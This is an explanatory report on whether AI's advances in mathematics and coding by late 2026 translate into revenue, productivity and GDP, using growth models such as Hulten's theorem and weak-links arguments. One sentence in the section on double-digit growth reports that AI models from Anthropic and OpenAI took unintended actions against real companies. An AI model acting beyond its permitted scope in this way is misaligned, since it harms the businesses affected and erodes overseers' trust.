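# Whether AI's gains in mathematics and coding become economic gains

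## What the question is and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and they write most of the new code at some of the companies that build them. A separate question is how much of this work people use, pay for or grow richer from. The output of proofs and code has multiplied within about two years, but most firms' accounts and governments' national accounts have changed far less.

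Such a gap could have several causes. The economic gains may be delayed while firms learn to use the new tools. They may already exist in forms that accountants and statisticians do not record. Or much of the new work may be worth little. All of these can be true at once, for different kinds of work.

### AI mathematics and AI coding in December 2026

As late as July 2025 the notable result was a school contest. Several AI models solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* recounts, and every one of those problems had a known answer. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published an AI system's solution to a problem that had none. Mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether a smooth flow of fluid, as the Navier–Stokes equations describe it, can break down. The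 proof in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) establishes that it can: the motion can "blow up" within a finite time. The problem carries a prize of a million dollars. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the company ran as many as 10,000 copies of its system at once for about 88 hours, spent millions of dollars on computing, and said it would not claim the money. (The computing cost more than the prize would have paid.)

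The Riemann hypothesis, the claim that the distribution of prime numbers never strays too far from an expected pattern, followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, proved it with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. He released a formal proof, which is a proof written so that a computer can check it line by line, in 17 million lines of the language Lean. Checking a major result usually takes months, but this one took a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent checking programs had accepted it.

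Between these two, on 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 AI-generated papers, in 372 groups, after giving its model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took little computing, the equivalent of about three hours on ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

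Coding has changed as quickly. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its own codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous fall. Both companies make AI and have strong reasons to use it. Nobody has measured the share across the whole software industry, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

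### One small firm, from capability to GDP

Suppose five people run a company that sells appointment software to 500 veterinary clinics for $100 a month each. If better AI makes a country richer, it does so through its effects on businesses like this one.

The chain starts with capability, which is what an AI system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Suppose a coding agent (an AI system that writes, runs and revises code over many steps with little supervision) passes a test that requires it to build a feature that texts reminders to customers. Nothing has changed at the firm yet. Use begins when one of the firm's five people gives the agent that job. Much capability is never used, because someone has to hear of the tool, pay for it and trust it with the clinics' data.

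The agent then produces output, meaning countable products of work, such as 8,000 lines of code and one new version of the software. Value is what the output is worth to its users, and economists usually measure it by the most a user would pay. A clinic that would have paid up to $150 a month for the old software might pay up to $210 for the new version because fewer pet owners forget their appointments. Output can double without adding value, for example if the agent writes another 8,000 lines for a feature that no clinic ever opens.

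Revenue is the part of the value that the seller collects, and the customers keep the rest. The split depends heavily on competition. Without rivals, the firm might charge $120 for the improved software. But rivals can use the same coding agent, and if one offers the same features for $70, the firm has to match that price or lose its clinic customers.

| | Price per clinic per month | Value to all clinics per year | Firm's revenue per year | What the clinics keep |
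|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | $100 | $900,000 | $600,000 | $300,000 |
| With reminders, no rival | $120 | $1,260,000 | $720,000 | $540,000 |
| With reminders, rival at $70 | $70 | $1,260,000 | $420,000 | $840,000 |

Between the first row and the last, the software becomes 40% more valuable, but the firm's revenue falls by 30%. Competition has passed the whole gain to the clinics, along with some of the firm's old income. An investor reading the firm's accounts would conclude that AI had done harm, and would be right about their own investment.

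Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Statisticians can calculate it by adding up each firm's sales minus its purchases from other firms. If the software company takes in $420,000 and spends $50,000 on rented servers and AI subscriptions, it contributes $370,000. The $840,000 that the clinics keep is not a separate item in this sum, though parts of it are counted elsewhere. For example, if a vet fills a formerly missed appointment with another patient, the extra fee adds to GDP. GDP does not count the benefit to a vet who goes home early instead.

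Economists use the term "pass-through" for the share of a gain at one stage that carries over to a later stage. It can be large between one pair of stages and zero between the next.

Engineers and economists use the word "productivity" differently. An engineer who ships twice as much code may report that her productivity has doubled. Economists define labour productivity as output per hour worked, with output valued at constant prices. This means that statisticians value this year's output at an earlier year's prices, so that price changes alone do not count as growth or decline. The five people work 10,000 hours a year between them. They sold 500 subscriptions before the reminders and they sell 500 after. At the old price of $100 a month, that comes to $60 an hour in both years, however much code they wrote. The figure rises to $72 if statisticians judge the new version to be a better product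 and count each subscription as, say, 1.2 of the old ones. It rises to $75 if four people can now do the work of five.

### The theorem and the theorem-prover

Mathematical ability could enrich an economy in two ways, and arguments about AI often slide from one to the other.

The direct route is for someone to use a theorem to build a better product or method. The Riemann proof seems unlikely to lead to much of this in the near term, because mathematicians had long ago derived hundreds of results by assuming the hypothesis was true. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) finds it arguable that the proof will not change many people's lives. A theorem also has to reach someone who understands it well enough to apply it. The essayist Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, argues that the value of any discovery is limited by what people can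 make of it. If so, human understanding is now a bottleneck, a necessary step that has not sped up and so limits the whole process. OpenAI appears to take the problem seriously, since it has promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding the major results that AI produces.

The other route runs through the ability. A system that can keep a very long argument straight might also plan a delivery network or find the flaw in a contract. In that case the theorems could be commercially worthless and the system that proved them worth a great deal, much as a chess prodigy's games earn little while the same mind might do well in business. (Or might not, which is the difficulty.)

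A verifiable task is one whose result a machine can check automatically and with little computation. A formal proof meets this definition in the strictest sense. Mathematics is the most verifiable of the major fields of knowledge, as Alberto points out, and this makes it comparatively easy to train a model on, because developers can reward the model for answers they know to be right. Most paid work can't be checked this way, and code can be checked only in part. The veterinary firm can test automatically whether a reminder goes out at nine in the morning, but it has to wait to hear from the clinics whether pet owners welcome the message or block the number. So skill at proofs might carry over well to the parts of a job that a machine can check, but poorly to the rest.

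Evidence about one route is weak evidence about the other. If nobody ever finds a use for the Navier–Stokes proof, that is not evidence against carry-over. Strong sales of coding agents also would not show that any theorem had been useful.

### How code becomes software that people use

A programmer, or an agent, writes some code and saves the change as a "commit". They then send their commits to a shared copy of the project (a "push"), usually on a site such as GitHub, the largest of its kind. When the work seems ready, its author opens a pull request, a set of changes submitted for review. Automatic tests run, and a colleague reads the code, may ask for alterations, and approves or rejects it. After approval, someone merges the changes into the main version of the program. The firm later gathers the merged changes into a release, the version that customers get. The clinics may delay installing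 it, and their receptionists may not use the new feature.

Published figures about AI and code come from different points along this path and are easy to confuse. GitHub counts pull requests, which only ask for code to be reviewed, and some fail that review. Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the pull requests opened in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Agents started 110 million in September, about six times as many as in March. Together, these figures imply that the total from people and agents more than doubled in six months.

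Anthropic's figures measure code one stage later, after it is merged. A typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. When the company polled 130 of its research staff, the median guess at the gain in output was about fourfold. Mentat's *The lab that wants a brake* quotes Anthropic calling the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement". Staff guesses are a weak measure too, but the gap between the two figures is a reason to be wary of measuring output in lines of code, since an agent may use 400 lines where a careful person would use 100.

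The percentage of code that AI writes is even harder to interpret. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* objects that nobody knows how to convert that percentage into a speed-up for engineers. The percentage also depends on what one counts, for instance whether one includes scripts that a programmer runs once and deletes. The number of merged pull requests is somewhat closer to a measure of what customers receive. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* calls it an incomplete measure of a team's speed but a close proxy for what teams care about, such as shipping features. That may be right inside a well-run company, but even there, merged code can increase sharply without an equal increase in releases, and customers may not like what is released.

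### Which links each kind of evidence covers

No one has traced an AI gain all the way from a test score to GDP, and each available method covers only part of the path.

Tests of AI systems measure only capability, while randomised trials measure how AI affects workers' output. Researchers randomly choose which workers get an AI tool, so any sizeable difference in output between the groups is probably due to the tool. But most trials last weeks or months, cover tasks that the researchers picked, and end before a customer has seen the work. Records from sites like GitHub cover years and millions of projects, and sometimes include downloads by users. They don't include prices, though, or show what the same programmers would have done without AI.

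Papers are the easiest research output to count, but a count would give a paper proving the Riemann hypothesis the same weight as one proving a minor lemma. Historians do assess value when they trace a theorem to its eventual uses, but they tend to pick theorems that turned out to matter, and the uses often took decades to appear.

Some researchers look inside companies for wasted work, meaning paid effort that adds nothing to what the firm's customers value. This research bears on whether more output creates more value, since a faster coding agent may only produce unwanted features sooner. Others compare small companies with large ones to learn whether the same tools yield more where fewer people have to approve each change, although such companies always differ in more than size.

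Economic models cover the most links between AI's abilities and economic gains, but their results are only as reliable as their assumptions. An economist assumes how much AI speeds up certain tasks and how the rest of the economy depends on those tasks, then calculates the effect on GDP.

Company and national accounts are the measures furthest from AI's technical gains. A company's books reliably record its revenue and costs, but not its customers' gains. In the veterinary example, the software firm's books would show a $180,000 fall in sales in the year its customers became $540,000 better off. National accounts include both the firm's lower fees and the clinics' extra patients, but statisticians cannot easily separate AI's effect on the total from that of interest rates, energy prices or a rise in the number of puppies.

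## Economic models of how far a gain in one task can spread

Suppose the five people at the veterinary software firm spend 3,000 of their 10,000 hours a year writing code. They spend the other 7,000 talking to clinics, deciding what to build, testing, selling and answering the phone. If a coding agent makes the coding ten times faster, it takes 300 hours, and the same year's work takes 7,300. The firm is then 10,000/7,300, or 1.37, times faster. Even if the agent wrote code instantly, the other work would still take 7,000 hours, so the firm could become at most 1.43 times faster.

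Amdahl's law gives the speedup of a whole job when one part of it becomes faster. It is named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. When a task that takes up a share p of the total time becomes A times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/A) times faster. However large A is, the whole job's speedup stays below 1/(1 − p). This limit can also be used to estimate p from an overall gain. If Anthropic's research staff were right in guessing that their gain was fourfold, and the mix of their work has stayed the same, AI must have sped up tasks that used to take at least three quarters of their time. Coding alone could explain the gain only if it used to take up that much of their time.

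### Hulten's theorem

Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978, gives a similar rule for how a single task affects a national economy. When a task becomes cheaper, total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) rises by roughly the task's share of total costs multiplied by its percentage cost saving. If bookkeeping makes up 2% of an economy's costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy becomes about 0.2% more productive.

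*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) applied the theorem to AI by estimating what fraction of tasks AI would affect and how much it would save on each. The result was a total gain of at most 0.66% over ten years. *AI Economics* (2026) lists the factors in this kind of calculation: the share of tasks that AI can do, the share of those where using it pays, labour's share of income, and the productivity gain per task.

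*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, gives an example for 2030. In it, labour earns 60% of all income. AI can help with 30% of the work people do, and they use it for that work 40% of the time. Each use cuts the cost by about 36%, or 0.45 on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying these figures gives a productivity gain of about 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or 3%. The model's exact solution is 0.029, so the approximation is close in this case.

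The formula's results depend on inputs that economists dispute. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu and reached a very different conclusion. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that Acemoglu estimated less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, while Aghion and Bunel estimated 0.7.

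The theorem becomes unreliable when the gain is large. If coding makes up 30% of a firm's costs and becomes 10% cheaper, both the theorem and Amdahl's law give a productivity gain of about 3%. If coding becomes ten times cheaper, the logarithmic version of the theorem implies that productivity doubles, while Amdahl's law implies that it rises by 37%. The theorem uses coding's share of costs before the change, but a tenfold fall in cost usually changes that share. The share shrinks if the firm wants only a little more code than before, and grows if the firm uses cheap code in place of other inputs, such as receptionists.

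Hulten's theorem also requires an efficient economy with constant returns to scale (twice the inputs give twice the output), and it covers only cheaper ways of doing existing tasks. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticises Acemoglu for leaving out AI's effect on research, where even mild changes might double the rate of productivity growth. Korinek and colleagues include research in their model and find that it adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, because research still needs physical work and new ideas become harder to find as the stock of old ones grows. They regard this as a lower bound, since they leave out some ways in which research and automation speed each other up.

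### A formula for pass-through

Amdahl's law assumes that the firm needs coding and everything else in fixed proportions. Real firms can substitute one for another to some extent. They can write a help page instead of answering the phone, or test the software less and fix more bugs later. Economists measure how readily firms substitute with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If one input becomes 10% cheaper relative to another and firms respond by using about 20% more of it relative to the other, σ is 2. If they use only about 2.5% more, σ is 0.25. When σ is below 1, the two inputs are complements, and plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of the other.

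With the same σ throughout, the gain to the whole is

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

G is how many times larger total output becomes, and A is how many times more productive the improved task becomes. θ (theta) is that task's share of total costs before the change, so 1 − θ is the share of everything else. ρ (rho) is an exponent calculated from σ, and it is negative when σ is below 1 and positive when σ is above 1. When σ equals 1, the formula would divide by zero, so G takes the limiting value A^θ instead.

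Suppose the improved task makes up half of costs (θ = 0.5) and becomes ten times more productive (A = 10). If σ is 0.25, ρ is −3 and 10 to the power −3 is 0.001, so the square bracket comes to 0.5005. Raising that to the power −1/3 shows that output is multiplied by 1.26. If σ is 1, output is multiplied by the square root of 10, or 3.16. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5 and the bracket comes to 2.08, which is squared to give 4.33. The same tenfold improvement therefore raises output by 26% when σ is 0.25 and by 333% when σ is 2.

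When σ is below 1, even unlimited productivity in one task gives a finite gain. Since ρ is negative, A^ρ shrinks towards zero as A grows, and G approaches (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)). With θ = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, this limit is 1.26, the same to two decimal places as the gain from a tenfold improvement.

| σ | Gain when A = 10 | Gain when A is unlimited | Gain when A = 10 and workers can move |
|---|---|---|---|
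| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 2.03 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.31 |
| 1 | 3.16 | unlimited | 3.16 |
| 2 | 4.33 | unlimited | 5.50 |

The last column shows why Amdahl's law, which allows no substitution at all, still gives a limit of 2 when the sped-up task is half the work, well above 1.26. Under Amdahl's law, people spend the hours they save on the rest of the job, while the formula above keeps the same labour and machinery in each task. If people can move freely to wherever an hour is worth most, σ − 1 replaces ρ in the formula, and the gain at σ = 0.25 rises from 1.26 to 2.03. At a small firm, a programmer with time to spare may start answering the phone the same afternoon, but in a national economy the equivalent may be a programmer retraining as a nurse.

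### Weak links and slow growth

Jones and Tonetti, two economists at Stanford, make the fullest case that complementary tasks will slow the effects of AI. They call these tasks "weak links" because total output depends on the scarcest of them. In their model, either people or capital (machines and software) can do each task, whichever is cheaper, but the economy needs every task. They set σ at 0.3.

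They first ask what would happen if AI did everything that software now does, with unlimited productivity. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so by the formula above GDP would rise by about 2% if σ were 0.5, and by less than 1% at their preferred 0.3. They then ask the same about all cognitive work, which they define as anything a person could do remotely on a computer and take to be a third of GDP. GDP would rise by a little under a fifth. This rise would happen only once, and if spread over ten years it would add less than two percentage points a year to growth.

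Both results depend heavily on σ. With σ at 0.5, unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP by 50%, and with σ at 0.75, GDP would more than triple. Both results also assume that displaced office workers never find other work, which is too pessimistic. If they all moved into the remaining occupations and did the work as well as the people already there, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48% by the same arithmetic, though it is optimistic to expect that of an accountant who becomes an electrician.

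The evidence for a low σ is indirect. Economists have often estimated how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole, and Jones and Tonetti cite results between 0.3 and 0.7. In their model these are upper limits for σ, because the estimates include the effect of firms handing more tasks to machines. They also note that computing power has grown enormously since 2000, but the share of income going to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper. Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5 and note that published estimates run from below one to above one. One estimate from software work is about 0.25.

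Jones and Tonetti argue that automation made people richer despite weak links because machines took over more tasks. Machines improve faster than people do, so productivity in a task grows faster once it is automated. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, American business would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity up to 2023.

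Nobody has records of which tasks machines performed in each decade, so for this history Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. They call this measurement "heroic". They find that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people across the private business sector, but that minimum drops to 0.1 points if the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate.

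For the future, they let automation speed up research, which leads to better machines and still more automation. They run this loop at two speeds. If machines improve as they have across business in general, growth rises only to about 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without the acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. (This second simulation begins with growth of 4.2%, about twice the usual American rate, so it describes an economy that nobody has seen yet.)

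Growth eventually settles at a steady rate if the strength of the loop is below 1, and keeps accelerating if it is above 1. Jones and Tonetti get 0.95 for business in general and 2.06 for the computer industry. Most of the difference comes from the speed of automation. Machines take over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year in business in general and about 4% in the computer industry.

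### The conditions for double-digit growth

Some people at AI companies expect far more. Anthropic's chief executive has spoken of growth of 10–15% a year, and one of the company's researchers has advised people to expect the economy to double repeatedly in the 2030s. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's capabilities are exploding but think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline and have bet that growth in American GDP per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

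They recommend thinking about the level of output before its growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, more than twice today's rate. At 16.6% a year, it becomes ten times richer in 15 years and a hundred times richer in 30. Many people who would accept a forecast of 16% growth would hesitate to accept that the economy will be a hundred times richer by 2056.

Moll and Imas readily grant that a textbook growth model can produce such numbers. Their objection is that five assumptions would all have to hold in the real economy:

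- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending a large share of their money on what AI has automated.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research and development, so that technology itself improves explosively.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, says automation would have to spread much faster than it ever has. The payments company Ramp found that 56.1% of the businesses it tracks paid for AI in August 2026, only 0.4 percentage points more than in July. Paying for a chatbot also falls far short of automating a job.

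The assumption about spending is the weak-links argument applied to what customers buy. Statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending. If software becomes so cheap that people spend 1% of their money on it instead of 2%, a further doubling of software output adds half as much to GDP growth as it would have before. People then spend more on whatever AI has not made cheap. Moll and Imas mention messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational goods", where customers care that a human provides the service.

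Many growth models leave out the need for buyers. Korinek and colleagues describe an "extreme" scenario in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, but in the model their lost wages don't reduce anyone's sales. The scenario does include weak links, with a σ of 0.5, and Charles Jones, of the weak-links paper, is one of its authors. Weak links limit how far a given set of automated tasks can raise output, but they don't rule out a few years of very fast growth before output reaches that limit.

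Complementarity also makes cyber incidents more dangerous, because damage to one essential link can stop the rest. Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that someone might use an AI skilled at software engineering to hack the financial system. In 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took unintended actions against real companies, and Nolan thinks this has arguably already damaged trust.

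The fifth assumption seems the most doubtful as a strict requirement. If machines could do all the work of production, including building more machines, several standard models would give double-digit growth even without automated research. Moll and Imas themselves observe that replacing labour with capital removes labour as a bottleneck. So their list is better read as a set of obstacles than as proof that growth would fail if any one assumption did.

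Moll suspects that AI insiders extrapolate from their own workplaces to the whole economy, and compares them with the industry insiders who misjudged Germany's gas crisis in 2022. But the comparison also counts against a very low σ. Many of those insiders predicted economic collapse if Russian gas stopped, because they thought nothing could replace it. When the gas stopped, the economy did not collapse. Firms and importers were better at finding substitutes than the insiders had expected, and firms might get round some of AI's bottlenecks in the same way.

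### Models in which growth explodes

Ordinary economies can add machines quickly but not workers, so each extra machine has fewer people to run it and adds less output than the last. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) surveys models in which AI removes this limit by letting capital replace labour.

In the simplest case, machines and people are perfect substitutes, and total output is what machines make plus what people make. Suppose each machine produces half its own value in a year, owners spend half of that on new machines, and 5% of machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 20% a year (0.5 × 0.5 − 0.05), even without new inventions, and before long nearly all output comes from machines and grows at about the same rate. If the machines also become better at making machines, the growth rate itself rises. Trammell and Korinek find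 that growth also accelerates dramatically under imperfect substitution, whenever the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour rises clearly above 1.

Land and minerals might then become the bottleneck, since nobody can build more of them. Trammell and Korinek point out that natural resources earn less than 5% of income and that this share is not noticeably rising. In one of their models, long-run growth equals the rate of technical progress divided by the share of income that goes to inputs people can't multiply. Labour and land together make up about 67% today, so technical progress of 1% a year gives growth of 1.5%. If machines replace labour and only land's 5% remains, the same progress gives growth of 20%. This result assumes that firms can keep replacing land with machines fairly easily. If land and machines are strong complements instead, the fixed supply of land eventually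 stops growth.

Trammell and Korinek are less confident that automating research alone would speed up growth. It would if many AI researchers could usefully work in parallel, but other limits on research may hold growth back. This less certain result is the one that best fits AI's present strengths, because proving theorems and writing code resemble parts of research more than they resemble making cars or houses.

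In GATE, a model built by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, large effects arrive well before full automation. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30% requires AI to do closer to 50–70% of tasks. The tasks in GATE are complements, with a ρ of −0.65, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.61. Growth is fast mainly because firms can build more AI workers far faster than a country can raise and train people.

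The pass-through formula helps explain why this result is so far from Jones and Tonetti's. If tasks that make up 30% of costs became infinitely productive, output would rise by 17% at σ = 0.3 but by 73% at σ = 0.61, before anyone changed jobs or built new machines. A 73% gain over three years is growth of 20% a year. So when automation is fast, a modest difference in σ can turn an ordinary boom into unprecedented growth.

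Potlogea and Ho tried to lower the GATE model's growth predictions by assuming that AI developers capture only part of the value they create, that investors doubt how much AI can automate, and that displaced workers never move to other tasks. Even with all three assumptions, growth was 12% a year once AI had automated 40% of tasks. They also acknowledge the model's failures. Its default version predicted 23% growth for 2027, which they considered extremely unlikely, and recommended spending $25 trillion on AI in 2025. Actual plans such as OpenAI's Stargate project involved around $500 billion. This fifty-fold gap is more likely to mean that the model lacks something investors could see than that investors were too cautious. For instance, GATE leaves out robotics and the slow spread of technology through firms, though it also leaves out some forces that would speed up growth, including ordinary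 technical progress.

Sytsma's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), a RAND study, compares a world where AI only assists people with one where AI agents can replace them. Across simulations running to 2045, the economy grows faster in the second world, by a mean of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6. Sytsma acknowledges that part of this gap follows from the set-up, because human population growth limits growth in the first world by definition. The size of the gap depends most on how many AI agents a given amount of computing power can run and how much of its income a country invests in computing.

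The boldest version extends to factories. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task as well as a skilled person. It argues that AGI could soon do physical work too, because the machinery it would need is fairly easy to build. The essay uses government tables of what every industry buys from every other to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could copy itself, and concludes that physical output would double about once a year without any new technology. The tables are real data, but the conclusion depends mostly on the claim about machinery. If robots that can rewire an old house take 20 years to develop, the yearly doubling would not begin until then.

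### Whether any task stays with people

Jones and Tonetti's own simulations show where the two camps disagree. They run each simulation under three assumptions: machines eventually do every task, people keep 3% of tasks permanently, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential task. Infinite income is impossible, so at that point the model no longer describes a real economy. If an essential human task remains, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at it, perhaps 0.5% a year.

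Even a small share of tasks left to people can greatly limit economic growth. If machines perform 95% of tasks with unlimited productivity and people must do the other 5%, then at σ = 0.3 output rises to about 3.6 times its original level and almost stops growing. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may still do for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and running a kindergarten class.

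Low substitution therefore delays an explosion but can't prevent one if machines eventually do everything. People who agree about every benchmark result in 2026 could still disagree completely about 2060, depending on whether they think some tasks will always need humans. For the next decade or so, that question matters much less than how fast machines improve. When machines improve at the general business rate, all three of Jones and Tonetti's paths look the same for about 75 years.

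In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks the weak-links model explains past growth well but is unlikely to persuade AI optimists. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves every task, whereas companies have strong reasons to aim their research at the bottlenecks. It does not distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot describe AI that improves itself. Its parameters come from more than 40 years of data, and AI may be changing those parameters. Coey would add "digital workers" as a separate input that firms can multiply at will, and would let people and machines work together on the bottleneck tasks.

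Companies have good reason to aim research at bottlenecks, because the scarcer a task becomes, the more they can earn by automating it. But inventors have always had that incentive, and the historical data already reflect it. Digital workers would help only if they could do the remaining tasks, which is what the original disagreement is about. Coey admits that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

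Economists could measure several of these assumptions now. Cost shares are already in the national accounts. To estimate σ, economists can track whether a kind of work's share of spending falls when AI makes it cheaper. If it does, σ is probably below 1. Ramp's data, as Nolan reports them, offer a rough illustration. The price of a million tokens (the units in which AI companies charge for text) fell 41% between March and August 2026. In August, spending per employee fell 9.7% among the 1% of firms that spend most on AI. Ramp warns that the sample is small and that August may be a slow month, and AI is only one input among many, so these figures are far from an estimate of σ.

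The pace of automation can also be measured, and it matters more than almost anything else in the weak-links model. Researchers could survey firms every year about whether people or machines perform each of several hundred tasks, instead of relying on ChatGPT for this information. Automating about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks a year would support the slow path, while 4% across the whole economy would support the fast one. Labour statistics can show how many displaced workers find other jobs and how well those jobs pay. Once a robot factory exists, engineers can measure how long it takes to produce the equipment for another one.

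Surveys cannot establish whether people will always do some task, or whether parameters from the past will hold once AI does much of the research. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups remain far apart, even when they have incentives to agree, because of their starting beliefs rather than their beliefs about AI. Economists can point to two centuries of fairly steady growth. Trammell and Korinek reply that the Industrial Revolution broke with earlier patterns of growth, and that growth could accelerate again.

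## Tests of whether skill in mathematics carries over to other work

All the models above depend on how many tasks AI can take over, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has persuaded some people that it can take over nearly all of them. Ten days after the proof, the columnist Munchau (2026) made this inference in the headline *If AI can crack Riemann, it can do your job*. He is less worried about mathematicians than about everyone else. He expects mathematicians to keep working, making sense of AI's proofs and asking the interesting questions that AI has not yet asked. He also notes that radiologists still have jobs, although the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted they would not.

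The headline depends on the premises that proving the Riemann hypothesis is harder than almost any job, and that whoever can do a harder thing can do an easier one. The second premise is a fair rule of thumb for people, since someone who can prove theorems can usually learn bookkeeping. It fails for a pocket calculator, which divides faster than any bookkeeper but can't do the rest of the job. AI models are far more general than calculators, so the rule might hold for them to some extent, and researchers can test how far.

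### Hilton's case for a gap of several years

In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* (2025), Jacob Hilton, who works on the theory of AI safety, argued that AI might become vastly better than people at mathematics while still doing most office jobs worse than they do. He counted a system as "vastly superhuman" if it could return a formal proof or disproof within about two hours for any problem that a human mathematician could have solved in ten years. He thought such a system plausible within four to eight years, and doubted that AI would automate more than a few percent of the economy by 2033.

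His main reason was that proofs are verifiable, which gives developers feedback for training a model that is easy to obtain. Board games and video games offer similarly easy feedback, and researchers reached superhuman play in them with relatively little effort.

Suppose instead that a developer wanted to train a model to choose the veterinary software firm's next feature. One attempt might take a year and involve 500 clinics, and nobody would know afterwards whether a different feature would have sold better. Hilton expected companies to pay for such slow feedback once a task was valuable enough, but thought they could take years to build ways of collecting it. He therefore found a lag of two to five years or more quite plausible. One reader added that a model can try again after a failed proof because the failure does no harm, and that very little paid work allows this.

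Other readers expected a smaller gap. One guessed that the models that did well at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad had learned by having AI check proofs written in ordinary language, without translating them into formal code. If such checking became reliable, the same method might work for software engineering and other tasks that are easier to check than to do. Hilton agreed about the Olympiad but thought training still depended on problems with known answers, which run out once a model is better than the people who supply them. He expected easily checked programming to stay close to mathematics and most other work to lag.

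The same discussion raised AI research, which Hilton had deliberately left out of his forecast. Much of it consists of code and small experiments that are cheap to check. A reader thought that fully automating the engineering side could make AI progress about three times faster. In that case, AI would learn office work sooner even if none of its mathematical skill carried over directly. (The reader still accepted Hilton's central claim.)

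Another reply relied on the Curry–Howard correspondence, a result in logic by which a formal proof is also a kind of computer program, so a superhuman prover would be a superhuman programmer almost by definition. The argument is good when someone has stated exactly what the program must do, but at the veterinary firm, finding that out takes up much of the working year.

### Scores on tests built from paid work

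The Remote Labor Index tests this report's question fairly directly by giving AI agents jobs that clients have already paid people to do. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI. Human judges compare each result with the professional's, and the agent succeeds only if its work is at least as good.

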